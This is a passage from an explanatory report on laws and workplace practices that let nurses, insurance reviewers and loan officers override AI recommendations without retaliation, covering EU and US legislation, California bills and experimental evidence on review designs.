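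An employer could instead give more freedom to people whose overrides have a good record. Skill seems to last. In the bail study, a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the study could not reliably measure most individual judges' skill. A hospital ward or small loan office would have far fewer overrides to judge by, and for many of them would never learn what the other decision would have led to.

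## Legal rights to override and protection from retaliation

Employers normally decide how much freedom to give a nurse or loan officer, and how to treat one who overrides AI recommendations too often. A law can limit that choice by giving employees the authority to override, by making employers provide what employees need to use it, or by forbidding employers to punish them afterwards. Employees don't always get all three. A nurse who has only the authority may reject a sepsis alert, but may have no time to examine the patient first and may later get a bad appraisal for rejecting the alert.

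| Law or bill | Authority to override | Resources to use it | Protection afterwards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Training and "necessary support" | Only for people who report a breach | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU data protection law | Indirectly | None specified | None | In force |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes | Training and enough staff | Yes | National laws due by December 2, 2026 |
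| US Right to Override Act | Yes | Training and a staff committee | Yes | Bill |
| California AB 2575 | Partly | None | Yes, if the override was the only reason | Vetoed |
| California AB 1979 | Yes | "Reasonable steps" | None | Signed |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, many police and immigration decisions, and some medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the person overseeing it can decide not to use it or "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

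Article 14 is mainly a rule about product design. A provider can comply by building a reject button that works, even if an employee's manager tracks how often the employee uses it. Article 26 binds the employer, but it doesn't define authority or support or set a minimum time for a decision, and it preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources. If a bank gave a loan officer the same quota as the insurance reviewer in the earlier example, 200 cases in a shift, the officer could have the training, the authority and the button, but time for only six overrides.

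Neither article forbids retaliation. A lawyer could argue that someone who loses part of a bonus after every override doesn't really have authority or support. That reading seems sensible, but courts haven't been able to apply it because the high-risk duties haven't started. Most of them were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

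A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but the money does not go to the employee. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it. If whistleblowers show that they made a report and were then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. This could protect a nurse who told the authorities that staff were unable to reject alerts, but not one who only rejected an alert.

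### Meaningful human involvement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives employers a reason to allow overrides. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects and is based solely on automated processing. An employer can't avoid this by having someone approve everything the software recommends. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

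Poland's job-centre counsellors had the authority to change results but very little time, and they hardly ever did so. A government would struggle to present that as meaningful review, although the case is less clear because the counsellors also had influence over the answers.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to decide on loans. A bank therefore can't assume that having a loan officer simply sign each rejection puts it outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

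The right belongs to the applicant, not the loan officer. If the bank punished the officer for an override, rejected applicants might have a stronger case that nobody had meaningfully reviewed their applications, but the officer would gain nothing. The bank could also try to satisfy the rule by citing its written policy and a few overrides, without making overrides any easier.

### Protection for people who oversee gig work

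The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. If a delivery company's software recommends suspending a courier for fraud because several customers reported missing meals, Article 10 requires a human to decide. An employee might notice that all the complaints came from one building with a broken intercom and leave the account open.

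Article 10 also requires the company to have enough people to oversee such decisions, and to give them the competence, training and authority to do so, "including for overriding automated decisions". It protects these people from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. "Other adverse treatment" is broad enough to include a poor appraisal. This is the most complete protection in any of these laws.

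The directive applies to very few workplaces. It protects the employee at the delivery company, but not a nurse or a loan officer doing much the same kind of review. Another provision shifts the burden of proof to the company in disputes over retaliatory dismissal, but it refers to people who perform platform work. That clearly covers the courier, but not the office employee who kept the courier's account open.

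Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Employees generally can't use a directive directly in a lawsuit against a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, an overseer punished by a delivery company would usually have to rely on older employment law or try to claim compensation from the government.

### The Right to Override Act

No federal law in the United States gives employees a general right to override AI. A bill from Senators Markey and Blumenthal would create one in health care, including for the reviewers who decide what insurers pay for. The U.S. Senate text would require employers to let a professional override an output "in a timely manner" if the professional judged at the time that this was appropriate for the patient, whether or not the override turned out to be right.

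The bill doesn't mention supervisors' permission, even though Markey complained about the need for it when introducing the bill. An override would hardly be timely if a nurse had to spend a long time finding someone to sign for it. A rule that required a quick call to a doctor might allow a timely override, but it could conflict with the employer's duty not to substitute the software's output for the nurse's own judgement.

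Under the bill, employers would have to train staff in how to override, when overriding is appropriate, and what limitations and biases the software may have. They would also need a committee that met at least every three months to review how the policies were working. It would have at least as many non-managers as managers, and would include union members where there is a union. But the bill does not cover staffing or workloads, so nurses at a call centre that penalised long calls would have the right to override but no extra time to work out whether they should.

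The bill's rules on records could have more effect on daily work. The employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing *override data*, meaning any data on how far an identifiable professional follows or departs from the software. The bill seems to cover many of naviHealth's case managers, and sending a supervisor figures on how closely each one kept to the projected stays would presumably break the rule. But the bill doesn't define sharing, and a company might argue that passing figures between its own managers doesn't count.

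If the ban covers managers, it would also block some good uses of the data. A hospital could not easily give more freedom to nurses with a good record of overrides, or identify nurses whose overrides made care worse, just as most of the bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode. The bill would still let the hospital review the software's overall performance.

The bill makes exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care, and for cases involving malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. A patient's lawyer could therefore still show a jury that a radiologist had dismissed a correct flag. The bill also expressly gives no protection against a malpractice claim over an override. In the model's terms, it would remove the employer's part of the deviation penalty and leave the part that comes from the courts.

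Besides the punishments involving schedules, raises and reviews mentioned earlier, the forbidden ones include a missed promotion, a retaliatory investigation, lost training opportunities, and the loss of a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital. Protecting that right matters because many doctors who work in a hospital are not its employees. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. Employees could also sue for up to triple damages, lawyers' fees and temporary reinstatement while the case continued, even if they had signed an arbitration agreement before the dispute.

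A court could add $5,000 to $20,000 if an employer punished someone for an override, but $10,000 to $100,000 if the employer retaliated against someone for complaining or exercising "any right" under the bill. Overriding is presumably one of those rights, so employees' lawyers would try to claim the larger amount. It's not obvious why the bill has two scales.

The two senators introduced the bill on October 9, 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health committee that day. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

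### California's AB 2575

California came much closer to passing a law of this kind. Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026, and the California Nurses Association and the state's main labour federation sponsored it. In her statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), Ortega argued that employers press health workers to defer to software that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that the workers risk blame for following a recommendation that fails.

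The April version would have protected workers who overrode or followed almost any hardware or software used for patient care, and would have prohibited employers from using technology to replace professional judgement. Employers would have had to explain each tool to staff at least 90 days before first using it, and tell them that they were allowed to override it.

Legislators then removed much of this. In the successive versions collected by CalMatters, they first narrowed the notice about overriding to cover only overrides needed to meet the standard of care or obey the law. They later replaced it with a right to request information about the software, and the final version contained no disclosure rules. A plain notice might have told Beebe, before the alert appeared, whether she needed a doctor's approval to refuse the blood draw.

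GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the bill as the legislature passed it on August 31. The bill declared that workers providing direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement. It barred employers from retaliating or discriminating against them "based solely on" their overriding or relying on the output of a clinical decision support system that used AI. It did not cover insurance reviewers, since they don't provide direct care.

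AB 2575 would sensibly have protected reliance on AI recommendations as well as overrides. Unlike the AMA's proposed liability shield, it would have treated both choices alike, at least when the employer assigned blame.

Workers would still have had to follow their employer's written procedures, except for any that required them "to accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" the software. An employer could clearly have required a note in the chart, but it is less clear whether it could have required a doctor's permission. A hospital would call that an ordinary procedure, even though a nurse would see it as an order to refrain from overriding until someone else agreed. The bill also limited protection to decisions within a worker's scope of practice, which could matter if the nurse was refusing a test that a doctor had authorised in advance.

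### Who answers for a failure to override

The other half of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits by patients. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly recommends a drug, a nurse gives it, and the patient is hurt. The hospital or the software company might argue that the nurse's failure to catch the error was a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the link between the original mistake and the injury. If a court agreed, the company would owe the patient nothing.

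The bill would have abolished that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software, so companies could not have shifted all of the blame onto the nurse. A company could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault, or that it had clearly warned the hospital about the software's limitations. The clause also did not apply to malpractice claims against the licensed professionals who gave the care.

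California already prohibits a defendant from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Without AB 2575, however, a company can still try to argue that a nurse should have stopped the AI. This gives companies a reason to keep a person in the process even if that person has no realistic chance of catching mistakes.

### Could it have protected poor care?

A coalition of hospitals, insurers, technology companies and doctors' groups, including Kaiser Permanente and the California Medical Association, opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter sent to senators on August 18, warned that the bill would give health workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision. It argued that a hospital could face liability for responding to a clinician's error with peer review or discipline, and would have no way to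 deal with an override that hurt a patient. The association's *AI Issue Marks Final Push of Legislative Session* complained that the bill would create a "protected class" of health workers.

The sponsors responded in the text of the bill. The version that passed kept a worker's duty to meet the standard of care and let an employer defend itself by showing that it had acted because the worker failed in that duty. Legislators amended the bill three more times after the August letter, so some of the letter's objections no longer applied. The final definition of the software also excluded appointment booking and payment processing, which answered part of an earlier complaint from technology companies that the bill would cover harmless office tools.

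After the veto, the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* still said the bill would have prohibited a hospital from taking adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". That is true only in that harm alone would not have justified punishment. If a nurse had dismissed five correct sepsis alerts without looking at the patients, the hospital could still have disciplined the nurse for failing to examine them, just as it could if it had no AI.

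The objection is stronger for someone who is careful but not very good. Another nurse might examine every patient, record a plausible reason for each override, and still be wrong more often than the software. Each decision might still meet the standard of care because a competent nurse could have made it. If the hospital moved the nurse to other work because of the overrides alone, it might break the law. In bail courts, most decision-makers seem to be like this nurse. Hospitals may well be different, because nurses see their patients, but a law that protected every honest override would protect some harmful ones.

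A legislature could reduce this problem by allowing retraining and confidential review while forbidding dismissal, demotion and lost pay. AB 2575 would have banned retaliation and discrimination without listing what counted as either, so a hospital would have had to guess whether sending a nurse for retraining was retaliation.

### The veto and the law that remained

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. Azra Bihorac summarises his veto message in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Newsom objected that the protection from retaliation would require the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. He did not discuss the clause about lawsuits in the message, so his view of it is unknown.

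The final text had tried to meet this concern by saying that the commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and that the findings would not settle any malpractice case or action against a licence. The commissioner only had to determine why the employer had acted, which often requires no medical knowledge. For example, if a hospital had only warned ten nurses for similar mistakes but dismissed the one nurse who had overridden an alert, the commissioner could conclude that the override was the reason for the dismissal.

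Cases would be harder to decide if the hospital had never dealt with a similar mistake. The commissioner would then have to judge whether the override was bad enough to explain a dismissal, which is partly a clinical question. But labour agencies already handle technical disputes. The US Labor Department, for example, investigates complaints from airline workers who say they were punished for raising safety concerns. California could also have let the commissioner ask the nursing or medical board for an opinion. Newsom's objection was a good reason to add that step, but a weaker reason to leave workers with no protection.

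The Assembly had approved the final version 51 to 16. Overturning a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic, the law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision support software informs their care, and prohibits AI from independently doing work reserved for licensed professionals. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists the law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call".

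AB 1979 therefore strengthens the authority to override but doesn't protect those who use it from retaliation. A regulator or court might eventually read "reasonable steps" generously, to include enough time and a quick way to reject an output, or might accept a paragraph in the staff handbook as sufficient. A nurse dismissed for an override could try to use the law indirectly, because California courts allow claims over dismissals that violate an important public policy. Such a claim would do little for a nurse who kept the job but was denied a promotion.

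An older California law may help some nurses more. It protects hospital staff who complain about unsafe care. If a hospital knew about a complaint and punished the employee within 120 days of it, the law presumes that the complaint was the reason unless the hospital proves otherwise. A nurse who overrides an alert and also reports it as unsafe is therefore better protected than one who only overrides it. Hart had no time to file a complaint before refusing to start the fluids in Nevada, but a nurse in the same position in California could file one that afternoon.

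Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on unions' list and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. One of the new laws prohibits employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. If software flagged a nurse for overriding its recommendations too often, a manager would have to review the case. But that manager would also be deciding whether to reject an AI recommendation, and might have an adherence target too.

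### What a worker has to prove

In a typical retaliation case, the worker must first show that they did something the law protects, that the employer knew about it, and that the employer then treated them badly. The first two may be easy with an override, because the software records it and often sends managers a report. The worker must then connect the treatment to the override, and how hard that is depends on a few words in the law.

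Suppose a hospital promotes nurses who score at least 80 out of 100 on an appraisal. A manager takes points off for overrides and for lateness, and three nurses miss the promotion.

| Points lost | Score | Were overrides the only reason? | Would the nurse have passed without that deduction? | Did overrides play any part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 for overrides | 75 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 15 for overrides, 10 for lateness | 75 | No | Yes | Yes |
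| 5 for overrides, 25 for lateness | 70 | No | No | Yes |

Under a literal reading of AB 2575's "based solely on", only the first nurse would have won. The second would have lost because she had been late, even though she would have been promoted if the manager had ignored her overrides. Few employees have a spotless record, so an employer that wanted to punish overrides could usually have cited something else. Amber Lynch, the case manager who lost her job at naviHealth, had missed paperwork deadlines as well as the length-of-stay target. She worked in Georgia and in a different kind of job, but under a "solely" test her employer could easily have defended itself by citing the missed deadlines.

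The Senate bill prohibits punishment "because" of an override. US courts usually take that word to mean that the punishment would not have happened without the override, so the second nurse would win too. For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill borrows a rule more favorable to workers from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. The worker only has to show that the override contributed to the decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the override. All three nurses would pass the first step, but the hospital could still defeat the third by proving that it never promoted anyone who had lost 25 points for lateness.

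In 2024, the US Supreme Court considered the same rule in a case brought by an employee of the bank UBS, and held that a worker doesn't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. This would help workers whose managers believed they were only enforcing a performance target. However, the Senate bill applies the rule only to complaints made to the department. An employee who went straight to court, where the larger awards are available, might have to meet the harder test.

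### Slow promotions and poor appraisals

Appraisals seldom break down how a rating was reached. A manager who dislikes overrides may write that a nurse "needs to work better with the team", and may sincerely believe it. Under the Senate bill, a bad review or a missed promotion counts as punishment, so the employer can't dismiss it as trivial, but the nurse would still have to show that the manager was motivated by the overrides.

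Retaliation is harder to prove when an employer withholds a promotion than when it dismisses someone. If a dismissal comes a week after an override, the timing is evidence, but a promotion that never comes has no date to compare with the override. Suppose nurses at a hospital have a 20 percent chance of promotion each year, and managers quietly halve it for those who override often. A nurse treated fairly would have a 33 percent chance of going five years without a promotion, and a penalised nurse would have a 59 percent chance. Five years without a promotion is therefore weak evidence of retaliation, even when the penalty is this large.

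Comparing groups of employees would work better. A union could ask for everyone's override rates and promotion records, and check whether frequent overriders were promoted less often than their colleagues. It would need about 200 nurses in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the promotion rate from 20 to 10 percent in a single year. A large hospital chain employs that many nurses, but a ward of 40 is too small. The union would also have to account for differences between the groups, because frequent overriders may be more experienced, work with sicker patients, or have managers who dislike them for some other reason.

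## Working conditions that make overriding practical

A nurse who misses promotions because of her overrides may never be able to prove it, so an employer that wants people to use their authority to override has to remove the penalties in advance. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that people may leave a wrong output uncorrected because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. Many of the paper's recommendations are expert advice, but researchers have tested some of the same measures, with mixed results.

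### Written reasons for both decisions

When only rejections require extra work, people reject less. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Some only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to type the right ones. Having to type corrections made people miss more errors but reject fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was slightly higher in the typing group, at 68 percent against 66 percent. An employer that worries more about missed errors than false alarms would still have been worse off with the typing requirement.

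Requiring a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for overriding it removes this imbalance. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this approach on 129 students at a US university who had drafted a short research proposal. Each student received eight AI suggestions, four of them with deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Students who could accept or reject suggestions without giving a reason accepted 65 percent of the flawed ones. Those who had to write a reason every time accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions and just as many of the sound ones as the first group.

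The reasons were often poor. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with comments like "it's reasonable", and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed one. Having to stop and write a reason may have helped even when the reason was useless. But the students had little at stake, and half of the suggestions were bad. Staff who see the same form hundreds of times a week may stop thinking about it, as the Saudi hospital staff who typed "CCCC" apparently did.

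Requiring a reason added about 22 seconds per suggestion, excluding students who accepted everything. For an insurance reviewer with 150 cases, that would take 55 minutes of a shift. Asking for a reason in a random tenth of cases would take less than six minutes. The software should ask just before the reviewer confirms a decision, so that nobody can avoid the question by accepting the AI's suggestion. Tao and colleagues asked every time, so asking at random might have a weaker effect.

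### Credit for disputed cases

Targets that reward speed can discourage employees from reviewing automated decisions carefully. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy.

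Time pressure may also affect what people believe. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants moved about halfway from their own first estimate towards the AI's. They seemed to move further when they were short of time.

An employer can reduce the pressure to accept AI recommendations by letting staff mark a case as disputed and lowering the day's target to allow for the extra time. This allowance should apply even if the employee eventually accepts the recommendation, because otherwise it would reward overriding. Some staff will mark easy cases as disputed to get a rest, so a supervisor should read a few of the disputed cases.

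The credit reduces the employer's output. A reviewer with a quota of 200 cases who overrides a tenth of them can finish only about 145 in eight hours, and somebody has to handle the other 55. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each shift, whereas most of the employers described earlier set a minimum.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

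Employees who record their own answer before seeing the AI's can disagree by leaving their answer unchanged, instead of having to depart from the recommendation. This may make a wrong override feel less like a loss, since their own view was the starting point.

Ujué Agudo, the Spanish researcher who recommended to the New York Times that people form their own view before seeing an AI's advice, has tested the idea. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. Wrong advice from an AI made them less accurate, especially if they saw it before giving their own view. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians also diagnosed most accurately when they received the advice after making a first diagnosis, and in that order they were better at telling good advice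 from bad.

But other experiments with doctors found no clear benefit. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave difficult cases to 70 US doctors. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so anything that made the doctors hold on to their own views was likely to lower their scores.

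Pride can make professionals resist correction by an AI. In an experiment reported in *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Deciding before they consulted the AI helped them with moderately difficult cases but could hurt in the hardest ones, where they tended to resist being contradicted. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants also decide first, but leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on AI or entrench a mistaken first opinion.

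Deciding first therefore seems most useful where staff know something the AI doesn't. Managers shouldn't see the first answers, because Almog's freelancers followed good advice less often when an evaluator could see them switching. The AI shouldn't see them either. Everett and colleagues noticed signs that their AI's supposedly independent analysis shifted towards what the doctor had already typed. Deciding first can't work for a sepsis alert, which is meant to draw attention to a patient the nurse may not have been worried about.

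### A colleague who answers quickly

Beebe, the Sacramento nurse, thought she needed a doctor's permission to refuse a blood draw. A hospital could instead name someone on each shift whom nurses may consult, and leave the decision with the nurse. The nurse would wait less and have a colleague who could later confirm that her reasoning was sensible.

A colleague who answers reviewers' questions needs time set aside for it. If ten insurance reviewers each ask about 15 cases in a shift and each conversation takes three minutes, the colleague will spend seven and a half hours answering them.

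Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested how second opinions affected online workers who used an AI to judge whether film reviews were positive. When workers always saw a second opinion, they accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but rejected more of its correct answers, and their accuracy didn't significantly change. In another experiment, workers could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked accepted fewer mistakes without rejecting more correct answers, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This is modest support for offering second opinions on request rather than always showing them.

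It made little difference whether the workers thought the second opinion came from a person or another AI. A hospital might want to use software for second opinions at night, but software can't examine the patient or share the blame.

Like a radiologist, an employee who rejects a colleague's opinion as well as the AI's could be more exposed. For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS checklist recommends that two people review the case independently and that the employer write down in advance how to settle a disagreement.

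### Checking accepted recommendations too

An audit that covers only overrides will miss errors in the recommendations that staff accepted. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 overrides were right, 40 of the 80 remaining errors were among the 900 accepted recommendations.

Reading a random tenth of the acceptances would reveal about four of those 40 errors, enough to suggest that there are dozens, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. The checklist suggests sampling a fixed share of decisions, such as 10 percent, and including different outcomes. The 2025 brief adds that employers should sample more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, but warns that this kind of review usually comes after any harm has happened.

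### Paying people to stay alert

Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less attentive by hiring 181 recruiters to assess résumés with AI of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with worse AI.

Employers can pay reviewers for accuracy, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describes this problem, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a proper check takes 50 cents' worth of the reviewer's effort and always catches any error the AI made. If the employer pays a bonus for every correct decision, checking earns the reviewer extra money only when the AI was wrong.

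| AI's error rate | Bonus needed for each correct decision | Bonus needed for each planted error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $10 |
| 1% | $50 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $10 |

The middle column is even worse for the employer than it looks, because nearly every decision is correct when the AI is good, so the employer would pay the bonus nearly every time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, any payment based only on accuracy has to grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Ordinary spot checks don't solve this, because the AI is usually right in those cases too.

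The proposed solution is to plant wrong recommendations and pay workers a bonus for catching them. The last column is for an employer who plants a wrong recommendation in 5 percent of cases. A $10 bonus then makes each check worth 50 cents on average, however accurate the AI is.

In a yes-or-no job, though, a reviewer could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. The employer therefore must include recommendations it knows are right and deduct money for rejecting them. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted cases. Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's own past mistakes, which look more natural. A hospital can't safely plant false alerts on real patients, but it can give staff old cases to review.

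Bonuses may do little to make people more careful. In the emissions experiment, offering one to the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, although it was only 75 pence and most people had little chance of winning it. A nurse who would be horrified to miss an infection already has a strong reason to check, and probably needs more time rather than a bonus. Wharton also recommends software that is predictably weak at certain tasks, so that people know when to look closely. Withholding uncertain recommendations would have a similar effect.

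### Reviewing a decision without its outcome

A careful override can still end badly, and managers will find it hard to ignore the result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave 692 people a version of the heart-operation case described earlier. Participants rated the same decision lower when the operation failed, even those who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

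Telling managers to judge a decision by what the employee knew at the time is therefore unlikely to be enough. Someone should remove the outcome from the file, leaving only the recommendation, the information available at that moment and the employee's note. The reviewer should receive the file in a batch that includes decisions that ended well, because a reviewer who receives a single file will guess that something went wrong.

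On a small ward, everyone will already know how the case turned out, so the reviewer has to come from outside the ward. The hospital should study outcomes separately, because it also needs them to find out whether its software works.

### Keeping override records out of discipline

Aviation has long learned from mistakes without punishing the people who report them. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where US pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems, including their own errors. NASA removes names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has no recent violations. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

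The regulator offers this leniency in exchange for information it might never get otherwise. An employer already has its override logs, so a comparable rule for a hospital would limit how it uses them. The hospital could use the logs to find bad alerts, but not to begin disciplinary action against a nurse. It could still investigate if a patient complained that a nurse had dismissed an alert without coming to the bedside.

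Like the Senate bill, this rule could protect people who are careful but often wrong, and make it harder to reward those who override well. To limit the harm, a clinical educator with no say over pay or promotion could see individual records and offer coaching. People with good records could also choose to share them.

The EDPS checklist recommends protecting people from reprisals if they halt an entire system because of a suspected fault, but it doesn't explicitly extend this protection to someone who rejects a single recommendation. It also suggests measuring how often staff override the system and reporting the figures to management. Reporting them for a whole department is harmless, but reporting them by name could easily turn them into an adherence target.

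A written policy may not change much if staff think their managers want something else. The 2025 brief describes a study of 1,400 professionals working on hiring and lending decisions, conducted by the European Commission's research service. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests openly. Employees will probably judge a promise of protection by what happens to the first colleague whose override goes wrong.

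### Telling people how their overrides turned out

Former naviHealth case managers often didn't learn what happened to patients after the payments stopped, so they couldn't tell which of their disagreements with the algorithm had been right. A hospital could give its nurses this feedback by sending each one a private monthly summary of the alerts she accepted and rejected, with what the patients' charts showed two days after each alert.

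Airport security gives feedback much faster. Its software inserts images of fake threats into X-rays of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this method for keeping people attentive. It works because the airport knows the right answer, which a bail court often doesn't.

Feedback can also mislead people, as news of a violent crime misled the bail judges. A monthly summary is safer than a message after each bad result, because it also shows the overrides that went well.

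### Staff committees and union agreements

Employees have more reason to believe these promises if they can enforce them. In Germany, a company with a works council (an elected body representing staff) generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which would normally include a system that logs each person's overrides. The council can insist that managers never use the log in appraisals. Elsewhere, a union contract can contain the same promise, and an arbitrator may be able to reverse a punishment that breaks it.

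Hollywood writers won a stronger right in 2023, when their union's contract barred studios from requiring them to use AI. A hospital is unlikely to let nurses switch off sepsis alerts altogether, so a nurses' agreement would be more useful if it covered who can override an alert, how fast a doctor must answer and who sees the log.

EDPS recommends giving workers' representatives a say in how employers design and use these systems. This is expert advice rather than a tested result, but it makes sense, since nurses know which alerts waste their time. But consulting a committee can delay repairs to faulty software, and a union may use its seat to bargain over staffing. An audit that both sides trust would at least give them the same data to work from.

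### Can people do the job at all?

All of these measures assume that someone with enough time and protection could catch the AI's mistakes. But Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what oversight policies ask of them. Green also argued that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software, and that when the software fails, the person who was supposed to catch the mistake takes the blame.

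In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working. She called the checking "an impossible task".

Defenders of human oversight argue that it can work under the right conditions. EDPS summarises four from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: the person needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to reject it, and intentions that fit the job. Allegheny County's call screeners met most of these conditions, including having access to the correct records, and they caught many of the false scores. This shows that oversight is sometimes possible, but an employer still has to test whether its own staff can do the same.

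Green also wants evidence, and would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm, show that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before starting. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what to do until that evidence exists. Waiting, as Green proposes, is sensible where a wrong decision could take away someone's home or medical care. But waiting can also do harm, since most of the bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm they were overseeing.

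Human oversight may be a good safeguard for only a few systems. EDPS says employers shouldn't use software that needs frequent correction, while Wharton warns that people stop checking software that rarely fails. Oversight is most promising when errors are uncommon and staff can tell where to look for them.

### An illustrative redesign

Suppose an insurer has 2,000 claims a day and ten reviewers, each with a quota of 200. The software is wrong in a tenth of cases. Accepting a recommendation takes 2 minutes and overriding one takes 15, including five spent waiting for a supervisor's approval. In an eight-hour day, each reviewer has time for six overrides, so together they can correct at most 60 of the day's 200 errors.

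The insurer lowers the quota to 130 and replaces the approval with an optional call to a duty reviewer. It also adds some of the checks described above.

| Work in an eight-hour shift | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted recommendations | 117 | 2 | 234 |
| Overrides | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| Extra time to decide before seeing the AI's answer, in random cases | 10 | 3 | 30 |
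| Written reasons for either decision, in random cases | 13 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Calls to the duty reviewer | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Old cases with known answers | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| **Total** | | | **443** |

The other 37 minutes are for breaks and difficult cases. The insurer now needs 16 reviewers and one duty reviewer, seven more people than before. At $400 per person per shift, the additional seven cost $2,800 a day. If the reviewers can recognise every error, they will correct 140 more each day, at $20 each. That is cheap if a typical error denies someone a treatment they need.

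If the reviewers can recognise only half of the errors, the old team could already correct 60 of the 100 it noticed, so the new team would correct only 40 more, at up to $70 each. Before hiring anyone, the insurer should test its reviewers confidentially on old claims, with no time limit, to learn how many errors they can find.

If the results are good, the insurer could introduce the new workflow in a random half of its teams and compare them with the others.

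| Measurement | Sign that the redesign helped |
|---|---|
| Errors in a random tenth of accepted claims | Fewer errors |
| Overrides that a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome considers correct | A similar or higher share |
| Known errors caught during a shift, compared with the confidential test | A smaller gap |
| Override rates at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. | A smaller difference |
| Appraisals of people who override often | No worse than those of equally accurate colleagues |

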